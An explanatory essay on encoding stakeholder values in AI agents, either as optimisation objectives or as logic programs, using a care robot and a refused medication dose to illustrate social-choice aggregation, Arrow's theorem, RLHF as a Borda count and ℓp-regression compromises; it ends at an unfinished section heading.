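# Encoding stakeholder values in AI agents as objectives or logic programs

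## What the two encodings are, with a care robot as the case

Encoding stakeholder values in an AI agent means writing down what people care about in a form that a computer can act on. A stakeholder is a person or group affected by the agent's behaviour or responsible for it. Designers can express the values as a quantity for the agent to maximise, or as rules from which a program derives what the agent may do. Morgan and Wyner make the same distinction in *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, where they describe agents that run "either through optimisation or logic programs".

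The work belongs to machine ethics, which combines computer science and moral philosophy. It overlaps with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Vishwanath and Slavkovik's *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* distinguishes the two fields by their sources of guidance, with machine ethicists mostly starting from moral theories and alignment researchers more often starting from whatever people can agree on.

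A care robot offers a patient an evening dose of medicine, and the patient refuses it. The robot can accept the refusal, remind the patient later, or notify the nurse.

Robots roughly like this exist. In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson describe programming Nao, a humanoid robot, to bring a patient medicine, give reminders and e-mail an overseer when necessary. ElliQ, a talking companion robot that looks like a desk lamp, does part of this job in people's homes today. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) reports that ElliQ keeps track of medications and can notify a caregiver when its user feels unwell. Two of the paper's authors work for the company that makes ElliQ.

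### The basic terms

Vishwanath and Slavkovik define an AI agent as a computational agent that can act in an environment and relies on reasoning, learning or both to make decisions. The care robot fits this definition, and so would a program with no body that sent the same reminders by telephone.

A value is an abstract principle for judging actions and outcomes, such as autonomy or health. Morgan and Wyner reviewed 57 articles on reasoning with values and found that authors often use the word without defining it. Those who define it mostly use "abstract principles that guide behaviour". A goal is a concrete state of affairs that the agent is supposed to bring about. "The patient has taken the pill by nine o'clock" is a goal, and health is the value behind it. A robot given only this goal has no reason to stop nagging, because nothing in the goal counts against a tenth reminder.

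A value system is a set of values together with one party's ranking or weighting of them. Two people can have the same values but different value systems. For example, the patient and the patient's daughter may both care about autonomy and health but weight them very differently.

A norm is a rule saying that an action is obligatory, permitted or forbidden in given circumstances. For example, the robot must notify the nurse if a missed dose could cause serious harm. This rule is much more specific than "health matters", but somebody still has to decide what counts as serious.

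An optimising agent has an objective, a quantity that it tries to make as large as possible. The robot's objective might be a score that rises when the patient takes the medicine and falls a little with every reminder. When an agent faces a series of choices, designers usually describe its task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and rewards, which are numbers that the agent receives at each step. In the robot's MDP, "dose refused once, eight o'clock" could be a state and "remind" an action. The transition probabilities would include the chance that the patient takes the pill after a reminder.

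A policy gives the agent's action, or its chance of each action, in every state. "Remind after the first refusal, notify after the second" is a policy. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, describes the agent's aim as finding the policy with the largest return, which is the sum of the rewards:

G = r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …

Since chance affects what happens, the agent works with the expected sum. If the task never ends, the sum may be infinite, and *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual remedy, which is to shrink later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

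G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a reward of 1 at every step and γ = 0.9, the total comes to 10.

The Markov property requires an MDP's state to hold everything about the past that bears on the future, which affects the values a robot can act on. If the robot's state doesn't record how many reminders it has given, and nothing else in the state, such as the clock, reveals the count, then no policy can amount to "stop after two", whatever the reward. A designer who wants the robot to avoid trying a patient's patience must therefore first make sure that it tracks the number of reminders. The "value function" of reinforcement learning is an expected return and has nothing to do with values in the moral sense.

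A logic program is a set of facts and rules from which software called a solver derives conclusions. *EZSMT Version 3, Matured* (2026) contains a two-rule example written in letters, which we can replace with statements about the care robot. One rule becomes "notify the nurse if the dose is critical", and the other becomes "accept the refusal if the program cannot derive that the dose is critical". From these rules alone, the solver concludes that the robot should accept the refusal. If we add the fact that the dose is critical, the solver concludes instead that the robot should notify the nurse.

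Here a new premise has removed a conclusion, which cannot happen in ordinary deductive logic. It happens here because of default negation, which treats a statement as false when the program cannot derive it. Default negation suits rules with exceptions, but it is hazardous when information is missing. If the pharmacy's record fails to load, the robot accepts the refusal as it would for a harmless vitamin pill.

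Answer set programming (ASP) is the form of logic programming most relevant to values. Its solutions are consistent sets of conclusions, called answer sets. Gelfond and Kahl, quoted in *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs* (2024), interpret them as "sets of beliefs that could be held by a rational reasoner". A program can have several answer sets. If the rules leave open whether the dose is critical, the robot's program has two, one in which it reports the refusal and one in which it accepts it. Designers can also add constraints, which *EZASP* (2026) treats as rules with no conclusion. Constraints only remove unwanted solutions, such as any in which the robot both accepts the refusal and reports it.

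### Stating values or learning them

In top-down encoding, designers state the values and the agent applies them. In bottom-up encoding, the agent learns the values from data, such as a record of what experienced nurses did when patients refused a dose. The distinction goes back to Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005), and *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) still uses it to sort the systems it surveys. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) classes both logic-based and utility-based systems as top-down, which covers objectives and logic programs that people write by hand.

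Stating values explicitly is attractive because someone can later trace why the agent acted as it did. Morgan and Wyner add that top-down systems may reason more reliably than large language models. That argument is much weaker now that language models have improved, but the benefit of traceability doesn't depend on it. The approach is also laborious and brittle. Zhong and colleagues point out that people must still formalise all the relevant information by hand, and that few logic-based systems have been fully implemented in real life. The rules will also leave some situations uncovered, because no designer can foresee everything that might happen on a ward.

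Learning handles unforeseen situations better, but it allows less control over what the agent learns. Delphi, a language model trained on a large collection of people's moral judgments, agreed closely with human judgments on everyday situations, but critics found that they could steer its verdicts by rewording the question. A care robot with a similar weakness could act differently depending on whether someone wrote that the patient "declined" or "refused" a dose.

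The boundary between top-down and bottom-up is blurry, especially for reinforcement learning. Zhong and colleagues classify it as bottom-up because the agent learns from rewards. But in one of their examples, a survey chatbot receives a punishment for asking questions while its user is absorbed in a game. Its designers chose the value (respect) and decided what would count as a breach, while the agent learned when to speak. For stakeholder values, a more useful test is whether a person stated the value or a machine inferred it. By that test, a hand-written reward is top-down even though the agent learns its own policy. Zhong and colleagues concede in their survey that such sorting is partly subjective.

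Many systems mix the approaches on purpose. The Andersons took three duties as given: to secure the benefit of the medicine, to prevent harm, and to respect the autonomy of a competent adult. Reminding the patient too often, or notifying the overseer too soon, would violate the duty to respect autonomy. The Andersons used a learning algorithm to derive a general principle for balancing the duties from cases in which people had already settled the right answer. Under this principle, the robot should challenge the patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare.

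So that Nao can apply the principle, the overseer, typically a physician, tells it when the dose is due, how much harm missing the dose could cause, how much benefit could be lost, and how long each would take. As the hours pass, the robot recalculates how far it is satisfying or violating each duty. It reminds the patient when reminding becomes preferable to silence, and notifies the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

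ElliQ combines the two encodings more loosely. Its makers publish principles, and the robot adjusts its suggestions as it learns what each user likes and would rather not do.

### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

A robot can behave well without containing any representation of a value. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, by the philosopher James Moor, classifies agents with this in mind. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, as when a cash machine is made to hand out the right amount or an aircraft is fitted with devices that warn the pilot of the ground. An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about varied situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Moor places agents that merely have ethical effects below these two, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time, and full ethical agents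 above them, such as adult humans, who have consciousness and free will.

A care robot with a hard limit of two reminders is an implicit agent. The limit may well protect autonomy, but autonomy appears nowhere in the program, so the robot has no basis for working out a better limit if the ward's circumstances change. A robot that scores each action for autonomy, or that has a rule mentioning the patient's right to refuse, is explicit. It can cite the score or the rule when the daughter asks why nobody called her.

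Tolmeijer and colleagues object that Moor never defines an agent and that the levels don't help to tell systems apart technically. The objection has some force for a robot that learned its policy from a reward with a term for autonomy. The designers represented the value explicitly, but the finished policy may be just a table of states and actions, with no record of the reasons for them. Whether the robot counts as implicit or explicit depends on whether one looks at its training or at the finished policy.

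### The order of work

Zhong and colleagues divide the building of an ethical agent into three stages. At the source stage, people decide what "ethical" means for the agent and who gets to define it. At the decision stage, designers translate that definition into something the agent can use. At the evaluation stage, they check whether the agent's behavior consistently meets the expected standard. The survey does not cover the prior question of how much ethical judgment to hand to a machine at all.

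For the care robot, the source stage covers whose views about the refused dose count and how to combine them. ElliQ shows that the answer can differ between parties within one product. The robot promotes a goal suggested by a caregiver only after the user agrees, but healthcare professionals set the medication instructions if the user has connected the robot to them. The choice between an objective and a logic program comes at the decision stage. Evaluation is the least settled of the three stages. The field has no standard measure, and many of the systems in the survey have no evaluation procedure.

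Designers at the source stage usually draw on one of three families of ethical theory. Consequentialists judge an action by its results, deontologists by whether it follows the relevant duties and rules, and virtue ethicists by whether it shows good character. In the case of the refused dose, a consequentialist would weigh the harm of a missed pill against the distress of being overruled. A deontologist would ask whether a competent adult has the right to refuse, and a virtue ethicist would ask what a kind and honest nurse would do.

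Logic programs can express principles about consequences, and objectives can express duties. Zhong and colleagues report that Berreby and colleagues wrote consequentialist principles in ASP. Van Dang and colleagues turned Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into an objective. Those laws require a robot to prevent harm to humans, obey orders and protect itself, with earlier laws taking priority over later ones. Van Dang's home robot scores every action from −5 to 5 against each law, adds the scores and performs the action with the highest total.

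Under that description, the laws are no longer ranked. Suppose obeying an order scores −2 for harm and 5 for obedience, declining it scores 2 and 0, and neither affects the robot's own safety. Obeying the harmful order wins by 3 to 2. Adding the scores lets obedience outweigh harm, even though the laws gave preventing harm strict priority. A choice of encoding can make this kind of change without anyone having decided on it.

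### The refused dose in numbers

The care-robot case needs numbers for calculation, so each action gets a score from 0 to 10 for how well it serves each value. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Action | Autonomy | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | 10 | 0 |
| Remind again later | 4 | 4 |
| Notify the nurse | 0 | 10 |

Accepting fully respects the patient's decision but does nothing for the patient's health, and notifying does the reverse. A later reminder puts some pressure on the patient and may or may not get the pill taken, so it scores in the middle on both.

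Three stakeholders have a view, and each one's value system is a pair of weights that add up to 1.

| Stakeholder | Weight on autonomy | Weight on health |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Daughter | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Nurse | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The three agree about what each action does and disagree only about how much it matters. Real families rarely agree that far. The daughter might deny that calling the nurse reduces her parent's autonomy at all, and then the scores would be in dispute as well as the weights. The case also covers only a single moment, whereas the Andersons' robot tracks harm as it builds up over hours.

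An optimising robot would use a set of weights to combine each action's two scores into a single total, then perform the action with the highest total. A rule-based robot would apply its norms to the facts of the evening, such as whether the patient is competent and whether the dose is critical, to derive which of the three actions are obligatory, permitted or forbidden.

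## Deciding whose values count and how to combine them

The patient, the daughter and the nurse have each given the robot a pair of weights, but the robot must choose one response to the refused dose. The simplest way to combine their views is to score each action with each person's weights and add the three scores. For example, accepting the refusal scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 with the patient's weights.

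| Action | Patient | Daughter | Nurse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | 8 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Remind again later | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Notify the nurse | 2 | 7 | 8 | 17 |

Notifying wins, so the robot calls the nurse. This outcome depends on decisions about whose views to include, how to find out what those views are, and how to combine them. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) calls these three decisions standing, measurement and aggregation.

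Social choice is the derivation of group decisions from individual views, as in voting. Seth Baum argues that designers must make all three decisions before the system starts work, and cannot "let the AI figure it out". A robot that polled people on who should have a say would first need a list of people to poll. Countries have faced the same problem. In the United States, women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

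### Standing

Suppose the designers leave out the nurse, reasoning that the nurse is not the patient's child and has no right to overrule the patient. The totals become 11 for accepting, 8 for reminding and 9 for notifying, so the robot accepts the refusal, even though no stakeholder's values have changed.

*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Seth Baum, 2024) reviews two principles from democratic theory for deciding whose values count. The all-affected principle includes everyone a decision affects, and the all-subjected principle includes everyone who is subject to it. The first would probably include all three people, since the nurse has to come to the room and the daughter has to live with the consequences. The second is narrower. If only the patient is subject to the robot's decision, the patient's scores alone determine it, and the robot accepts.

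The all-affected principle is hard to apply to products with wide effects. A self-driving car that learns its driving style from its occupants gives standing only to them, although people outside the car also breathe its exhaust. Seth Baum cites a study in which energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how engineers programmed the car.

Some stakeholders cannot state their own views, such as patients who are too confused or future generations who do not exist yet. The usual remedy is a proxy who tries to describe the views the absent party would have, but this fails if the proxy substitutes their own. If the daughter speaks for a confused patient and accurately reports what the patient used to say about pills, the totals do not change. If she instead enters her own weights a second time, notifying scores 22 and accepting scores 8.

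Seth Baum extends the question of whose values count well beyond patients. Children under 15 make up about a quarter of humanity, and future people could vastly outnumber the living. Farm robots that learn their values only from humans could perpetuate the mistreatment of livestock. If AI systems had standing, whoever made the most copies of one could outvote everyone else. A care home has the problem of absent people on a smaller scale, because next year's residents will live with defaults that this year's residents chose.

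When there are too many stakeholders to ask, designers need a sample. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) suggests using the methods by which governments select citizens' assemblies, or letting stakeholders elect representatives. AI developers had mostly recruited people through crowd-work services such as Mechanical Turk. Crowd workers are easy to reach but may have no stake in the system whose behaviour they shape.

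Standing is also easy to abuse. Baum's 2024 paper looks for ways to rig social choice, much as a security tester looks for flaws in software. A designer can compare several defensible lists of stakeholders and pick one for the indefensible reason that it gives the preferred result. For example, a care home that wanted fewer calls at night could drop the nurse from the sum and describe the change as respect for autonomy.

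If an AI system follows the values of everyone now alive, outsiders can shift it towards their own values by killing people who disagree with them. Seth Baum points out that past genocides of Indigenous peoples have already biased any such system against the values those peoples tend to hold, including concern for nonhumans and future generations.

### Measurement

Even one person rarely has a single, consistent set of values. Seth Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future compared with the present. The studies found discount rates ranging from −6%, which means valuing the future slightly more than the present, to infinity, which means not valuing the future at all. Much of the variation seems to come from how the researchers measured the rates.

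The robot's designers could ask the patient how much health and autonomy matter, or watch what the patient does when the pill arrives. If the patient says that health matters most but refuses every second dose, either the statement or the behavior could reflect the patient's real values. Seth Baum describes a similar conflict in an environmentalist who drives fast. Her car would save energy if it followed her stated opinion, but not if it copied her driving.

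A third option is to work out what people would want if they were better informed and had thought harder. The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for a superintelligent AI. This approach appeals in the care robot's case because a refusal based on a misread label should not count for much. But long reflection can lead people to conclusions that most others would call worse. The philosopher David Benatar reasoned carefully to the view that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Idealising the patient's views would also let the robot overrule the patient's stated wishes on the grounds that a better-informed patient would agree.

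The format of the question matters too. Conitzer and colleagues want input that is natural to give, informative about people's values and usable by the system. Open-ended comments were natural and informative, but the system could not use them, so the researchers proposed training a language model to turn comments into ratings.

People may also exaggerate their preferences. Suppose the patient claims to care only about autonomy and gives it a weight of 1. The patient's scores become 10, 4 and 0, and the totals become 15 for accepting, 12 for reminding and 15 for notifying. Accepting, which had clearly lost, now ties with notifying because of the exaggeration.

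The median is harder to manipulate than the average. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one evaluator honestly rates a chatbot's response at 3 and two others give it 6, for an average of 5. By reporting 0, the first evaluator lowers the average to 4, closer to the 3 they think it deserves. The median stays at 6 either way. Likewise, the median weight on autonomy in the robot's case is 0.3 whether the patient reports 0.8 or 1. This protection holds as long as people only want the result to be close to their own view, but it also means that a patient's sincere strong feeling has no more effect than an exaggerated one. More generally, Gibbard and Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that under every reasonable voting rule, people can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly.

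Designers can rig the measurement of people's values with loaded questions. "Should the robot ignore a sick person who has missed a dose?" will produce different weights from "Should the robot report people who say no?" Other parties can try to change the values themselves, through disinformation or, at the extreme, forced assimilation. But teaching and honest argument also change people's values, so designers cannot treat every influence as an attack.

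### Aggregation

Once the designers have decided whose values count, the way they combine those values still affects the result. They might count the patient's views twice because the decision concerns the patient's body, or they might protect whoever fares worst by choosing the action whose lowest individual score is highest.

| Rule | Accept | Remind | Notify | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
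| Add all three people's scores | 13 | 12 | 17 | Notify |
| Add them without the nurse | 11 | 8 | 9 | Accept |
| Add them, counting the patient twice | 21 | 16 | 19 | Accept |
| Take the lowest individual score | 2 | 4 | 2 | Remind |

Reminding ranks last in all three sums but first under the fourth rule. Accepting gives the nurse a score of 2 and notifying gives the patient a score of 2, while reminding gives everybody a 4.

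Counting the patient twice violates anonymity, the condition that the result stay the same if two people swap ballots. Elections normally require it, but Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether AI systems should, since some evaluators may have more experience than others or may just be repeating what they heard.

All these rules depend on comparing scores between people. Adding scores treats one point as meaning as much to the patient as to the nurse, which nothing in the case establishes. Each person's weights add up to 1, so everyone has the same amount of concern to distribute, however much they actually care. If the patient feels everything twice as strongly as the others, correcting for this means doubling the patient's scores, which is arithmetically the same as giving the patient two votes. The choice of scale therefore also sets each person's voting power.

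The worst-off rule instead assumes that a patient with a score of 4 is as well off as a nurse with a score of 4. Suppose this is wrong, and all the patient's scores should be 3 points higher. All three totals rise by the same amount, so notifying still has the highest total. But under the worst-off rule, the robot switches from reminding to notifying, whose lowest score has risen from 2 to 5.

Some views do not fit on a scale. Psychologists use the term "protected values" for values that people refuse to trade against anything else. Seth Baum imagines one person who thinks nobody may pollute excessively and another who thinks nobody may restrict how people drive. An AI that measured the strength of these opposing views could find both infinite. A patient who regards refusal as an absolute right also holds a protected value, and a weight of 0.8 misrepresents it. The Jiminy advisor, discussed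 later, compares stakeholders' arguments instead of adding up their scores.

How a system groups people can also decide the result, just as redrawing voting districts can decide an election. Suppose the robot averages the scores within each of two groups and then adds the averages. If the patient and the daughter form a "family" group and the nurse stands alone, notifying beats accepting by 12.5 to 7.5. If the daughter and the nurse form a "carers" group and the patient stands alone, accepting beats notifying by 10.5 to 9.5.

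Another hazard is letting people gain more influence by giving input more often. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it, and a persistent minority taught it obscenities. A care robot that adjusted its weights after every remark would give the most influence to the relative who spoke to it most.

### Rankings and Arrow's theorem

Designers can avoid measuring how strongly people hold their views by asking only for rankings. The patient ranks accepting first, reminding second and notifying third, and the other two people rank them in the opposite order. Under majority rule, the robot notifies.

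Majorities do not always give such a clear answer. If three people rank options as ABC, BCA and CAB, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a cycle known as Condorcet's paradox. Different voting rules can also produce different results from the same ballots, as Conitzer and colleagues show with an example of 23 voters.

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
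| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Three established voting rules produce three different winners from these rankings. The Borda count gives each option 2 points for every first place and 1 for every second place, and C wins. Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places, which is C, and A then beats B. Ranked pairs resolves the cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, the one for A over B, and B wins.

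In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule based on rankings can have every property one might want. His theorem applies when two or more people rank three or more options. Suppose a rule accepts any combination of individual rankings and always returns a complete group ranking without cycles. Suppose also that it meets two conditions:

- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
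- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two, whatever they think of other options. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow showed that any such rule is a dictatorship: there is one person whose preferences always become the group's, whatever everybody else wants.

Aggregation is still possible under the theorem with rules that give up one of its conditions, and voting theorists usually give up independence. The theorem also does not cover the sums in the robot's case, because those use the sizes of people's scores as well as their order. Such sums do, however, require comparing scores between people.

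A care robot also doesn't need to handle every possible combination of rankings. As long as everyone agrees on how well each action serves autonomy and health, no pair of weights puts reminding first, because either accepting or notifying always scores at least 5 and reminding scores 4. Majority voting then cannot produce a cycle if the number of people is odd and there are no ties. If the daughter disputed the scores themselves, cycles could occur.

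Giving up independence means that adding near-identical options can change what the robot does. In the robot's case, notifying beats accepting by 4 points to 2 under the Borda count. Suppose the manufacturer adds three more ways of accepting the refusal, which differ only in what the robot says, and everyone ranks the four versions next to each other and in the same order. The six options are now worth 5 points down to 0. The top-ranked version of accepting gets 5 + 3 + 3 = 11 points against 10 for notifying, so the robot accepts the refusal instead of notifying.

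AI developers already use something close to the Borda count, mostly without saying so. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model that predicts which one people will prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof that, with unlimited data and a reward model that can give any response any score, the standard method ranks responses exactly as the Borda count would, by how often people prefer each one to a randomly drawn alternative.

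Such a method tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Real training only approximates the ideal case, since the comparisons are sparse and the reward model has to generalise. Near-duplicates are a bigger problem for language models than for care robots, because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Some developers clean the data before training by replacing the individual judgments on each pair with a majority vote. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the implicit voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks options by how many pairwise contests they win.

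### Finding a compromise between value systems

So far the robot has combined people's scores for actions. It could instead combine their value systems into one and act on the result. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, proposed doing this with ℓp-regression, a method that finds the compromise at the smallest total distance from everyone's views. For a single weight, such as the weight on autonomy, it looks for the number x that minimises

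[ s₁|x₁ − x|ᵖ + s₂|x₂ − x|ᵖ + … + sₙ|xₙ − x|ᵖ ]^(1/p)

Here xᵢ is the weight that person i gives and sᵢ is that person's influence. The parameter p sets how heavily large disagreements count. When p = 1, each disagreement counts in proportion to its size. If everyone has equal influence, the solution is the median when p = 1 and the mean when p = 2. As p approaches infinity, only the largest disagreement matters, and the solution lies halfway between the lowest and highest weights.

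The full method first combines people's judgments of how each action serves each value, then combines their priorities among the values. The robot's three stakeholders agree on the judgments, so they need a compromise only on how much weight each value gets.

| p | Weight on autonomy | Accept | Remind | Notify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
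| ∞ | 0.50 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

At p = 1 the compromise is the daughter's weight, which is close to the nurse's and far from the patient's. As p rises, the compromise moves towards the patient's weight until accepting and notifying tie. Lera-Leri and colleagues call the compromise at p = 1 utilitarian and the one at p = ∞ egalitarian, but many people would use "utilitarian" for the simple sum of everyone's scores, which matches p = 2 here. The egalitarian compromise protects the person whose weights are furthest from the result, whereas the worst-off rule protects the person with the lowest score for the chosen action. The worst-off rule selects reminding, which no compromise on weights can select.

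Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, applied the method to survey data from 34 European countries. They compared how strongly each country preferred religiosity to permissiveness, with 0.5 meaning indifference. When each country's influence matched its population, the compromise favoured permissiveness at p = 1 (0.444) and p = 2 (0.495), but religiosity at p = 3 (0.521). At p = ∞ it was 0.58, halfway between Georgia's 0.94 and Czechia's 0.22. Population has no effect at p = ∞ because the influence terms drop out of the formula. Likewise, doubling the patient's influence in the care robot example tips the p = 2 compromise towards accepting but doesn't change the compromise at p = ∞.

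The extremes can also discard most of what people said. In the second dataset, 795 residents of a Dutch municipality gave their views on energy policy. Other researchers had used these views to estimate how each resident ranked five values, including cost-effectiveness and protecting nature. At p = 1 those two tied for first, and from p = 2 to p = 10 cost-effectiveness led. At infinity all five values tied, because the midpoint between the highest and lowest ranks that residents gave each value was the middle of the ranking.

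Lera-Leri and colleagues had less success with the other step, combining the residents' views on which values were relevant to which policies. At p = 1, the compromise linked no value to any policy because no link had majority support, although 45% of residents had linked leadership to the plan in which the municipality takes charge. At p = ∞, every link came out at exactly one half.

The effect of a given p also varies between datasets. The compromise became practically identical to the one at p = ∞ at about p = 13 for the Dutch rankings, but at p = 6 for the European preferences. Lera-Leri and colleagues therefore advise decision-makers to plot the results across the range of p before choosing a value. This is sensible, but the plot also shows decision-makers which p will give the result they want.

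A single compromise may represent nobody, so *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) lets people form several groups, each with its own agreement. Everyone states how far they are willing to move, and the method links people only while the agreement stays within those limits. It also assumes that people resist moving most on the values they care about most. For a 0.1 shift in the weight on autonomy, its formula gives a resistance of (0.1/0.2)² = 0.25 for the patient and only (0.1/0.7)² ≈ 0.02 for the daughter.

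If nobody in the robot's case will move a weight by more than 0.2, the daughter and the nurse can agree with each other, but neither can agree with the patient. In tests on data from the same two survey projects, the method kept people much closer to their own views than existing methods did, as one would expect when several answers are allowed. It suits products that can behave differently for different groups, but does not help a robot that must choose a single action for a pill.

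### Whether combining views can replace moral judgment

Conitzer and colleagues argue that AI developers should use social choice theory because people's feedback conflicts and developers are already combining it, often badly. They say a principled method should be fairer to a wider range of people and may be more accurate on factual questions, since a diverse group is less likely to miss something important. People may also accept a system more readily if they had a say in it. Social choice theory has also identified many mistakes that developers can avoid, such as sensitivity to duplicates.

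Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, reply that combining people's views moves moral judgment to a different place without replacing it. They distinguish three kinds of aggregation:

- Value aggregation combines different moral considerations into one evaluation. It is the step that turned autonomy and health into the patient's score of 8.
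- Uncertainty aggregation combines evaluations when the designers are unsure of the facts or of the right moral outlook. It weights each possibility by its probability.
- Social aggregation combines the judgments of different people.

Uncertainty aggregation can look much like a weighted vote. Suppose the designers are 60% confident that the patient's way of weighing the values is right and 40% confident in the nurse's. Accepting then scores 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6, reminding scores 4 and notifying scores 4.4. A weighted vote uses the same arithmetic, but its weights represent how much say each person should have rather than how likely the designers think each is to be right. A designer could think the patient is probably mistaken and still believe that the patient should decide.

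Baum and Slavkovik use an example to show that the rule for combining values can decide an outcome without a vote. A website must decide whether to censor the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War, which shows a naked, injured child. Censoring it protects the child's dignity but suppresses a historical document. Leaving it up preserves the document and keeps a public-domain image available, but fails to protect the child's dignity. If the site permits any option with at least two points in its favour, it may leave the photograph up. If a single objection is enough to forbid an option, both options are forbidden.

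Social aggregation still involves this step. If the patient, the daughter and the nurse simply ranked the three actions, they would weigh autonomy against health themselves, in private, and nobody could inspect how. The designers would not have to do that weighing, but they would still choose the voters, the question and the rule for combining the rankings.

The two positions are closer than they appear in the reply. Conitzer and colleagues treat whom to ask, and in what format, as open questions, and they never claim that voting makes ethics unnecessary. The reply is a stronger objection to designers who adopt social choice to avoid thinking about ethics. But designers who adopt a fixed moral theory face these decisions too. As Seth Baum notes, someone must still decide whose welfare counts in a system built to maximise welfare. In a later paper, he adds that the standard for telling good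 influence from bad manipulation cannot come from society's combined values, because manipulation may already have altered them. He suggests a hybrid, in which a system mainly pursues a fixed goal such as total welfare and follows people's combined views where doing so does little to hinder that goal.

Some decisions may belong to an individual rather than the group. Baum and Slavkovik cite the economist Amartya Sen's liberalism condition, under which each individual has the final say on certain matters. Sen proved in 1970 that a rule cannot always guarantee this condition alongside other desirable properties, but the condition remains a natural requirement for a robot in someone's bedroom. A person's role can also give them the final say, as when a doctor has a veto. If a competent adult has the final say on taking a pill, the robot should accept the patient's refusal even though notifying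 scores 17. The daughter's and the nurse's weights would then matter only if the patient were not competent to decide.

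## Turning an agreed value into something a program can compute

A weight of 0.8 on autonomy has no effect until the robot can score how well each action serves autonomy. The scores of 10, 4 and 0 used so far are based on whether the robot obeyed the patient's refusal. A designer could just as reasonably base them on whether the patient was informed, since a refusal means little if the patient doesn't know what the pill is for.

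Suppose the robot accepts refusals without comment, its reminders explain what a missed dose could do, and the nurse sometimes explains and sometimes just insists. The scores might then look like this:

| Action | Autonomy, if it means obeying the refusal | Autonomy, if it means informing the patient | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Remind again later | 4 | 10 | 4 |
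| Notify the nurse | 0 | 5 | 10 |

As before, if autonomy means obeying the refusal, no pair of weights ranks reminding first. If it means informing the patient, no pair of weights ranks accepting first, because accepting scores 0 on both values. Switching from the first meaning to the second while keeping the patient's own weights lowers accepting's score from 8 to 0 and raises reminding's from 4 to 8.8, so accepting goes from the best action to the worst.

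The choice of test also affects whether the robot faces a dilemma. Morgan and Wyner (2026) say in *Values, Preferences, and the Root of Moral Conflict* that moral conflict arises when no single action respects all of an agent's values. The refused dose is such a conflict if autonomy means obeying the person. If autonomy means informing them, a reminder that explains the risks serves autonomy and may protect health too, so most of the conflict disappears. The table also leaves out an action that would score 10 on either test of autonomy, which is to explain the risks and then accept the refusal.

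The designer of a rule-based robot has to make the same decision. The rules might permit the robot to accept any refusal from a patient, or only a refusal given after the patient has heard the risks.

### How researchers represent values

For their review of reasoning with values, Morgan and Wyner searched three databases and the papers of two specialist workshops, and kept 57 of the 399 candidates they found. They considered only open-access computer science articles published in English since 2000, and their database search required the phrase "value-based reasoning" or "value-based argumentation". One workshop, Value Engineering in AI, supplied 16 of the 57 papers. The search could easily have missed a paper that put fairness into an agent's reward without using either phrase, so the review's counts represent one research community better than the whole field.

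Authors who agree that values are abstract principles still differ over what the principles do. Some use them as standards for comparing states of the world, and others treat them as broad motives that hold across situations. Atkinson and Bench-Capon sort goals into four kinds, by whether the agent should make something true, make it false, keep it true or keep it false. Getting the pill taken means making something true, and avoiding an overdose means keeping something false.

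Morgan and Wyner point out that many agents may not have goals in this sense and may just choose the best action at each moment. Good results then follow if the designers chose the values well. The difference matters when a patient is more likely to accept a pill at nine o'clock than at eight. A robot with the goal of having the patient take the pill can plan to wait, while a robot that only compares the actions available now may call the nurse too early.

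The review separates implicit from explicit representation, much as Moor does with ethical agents. Only four of the listed articles leave their values implicit. Explicit representations come in several forms:

- In 36 articles the value is an object, which is little more than a name such as "autonomy" that other parts of the program can refer to.
- In 12 it is a function that takes an action or a state and returns a score, like the columns in the table above.
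- In four it is a number.

A few articles use more than one form.

### Equality in a school-place program

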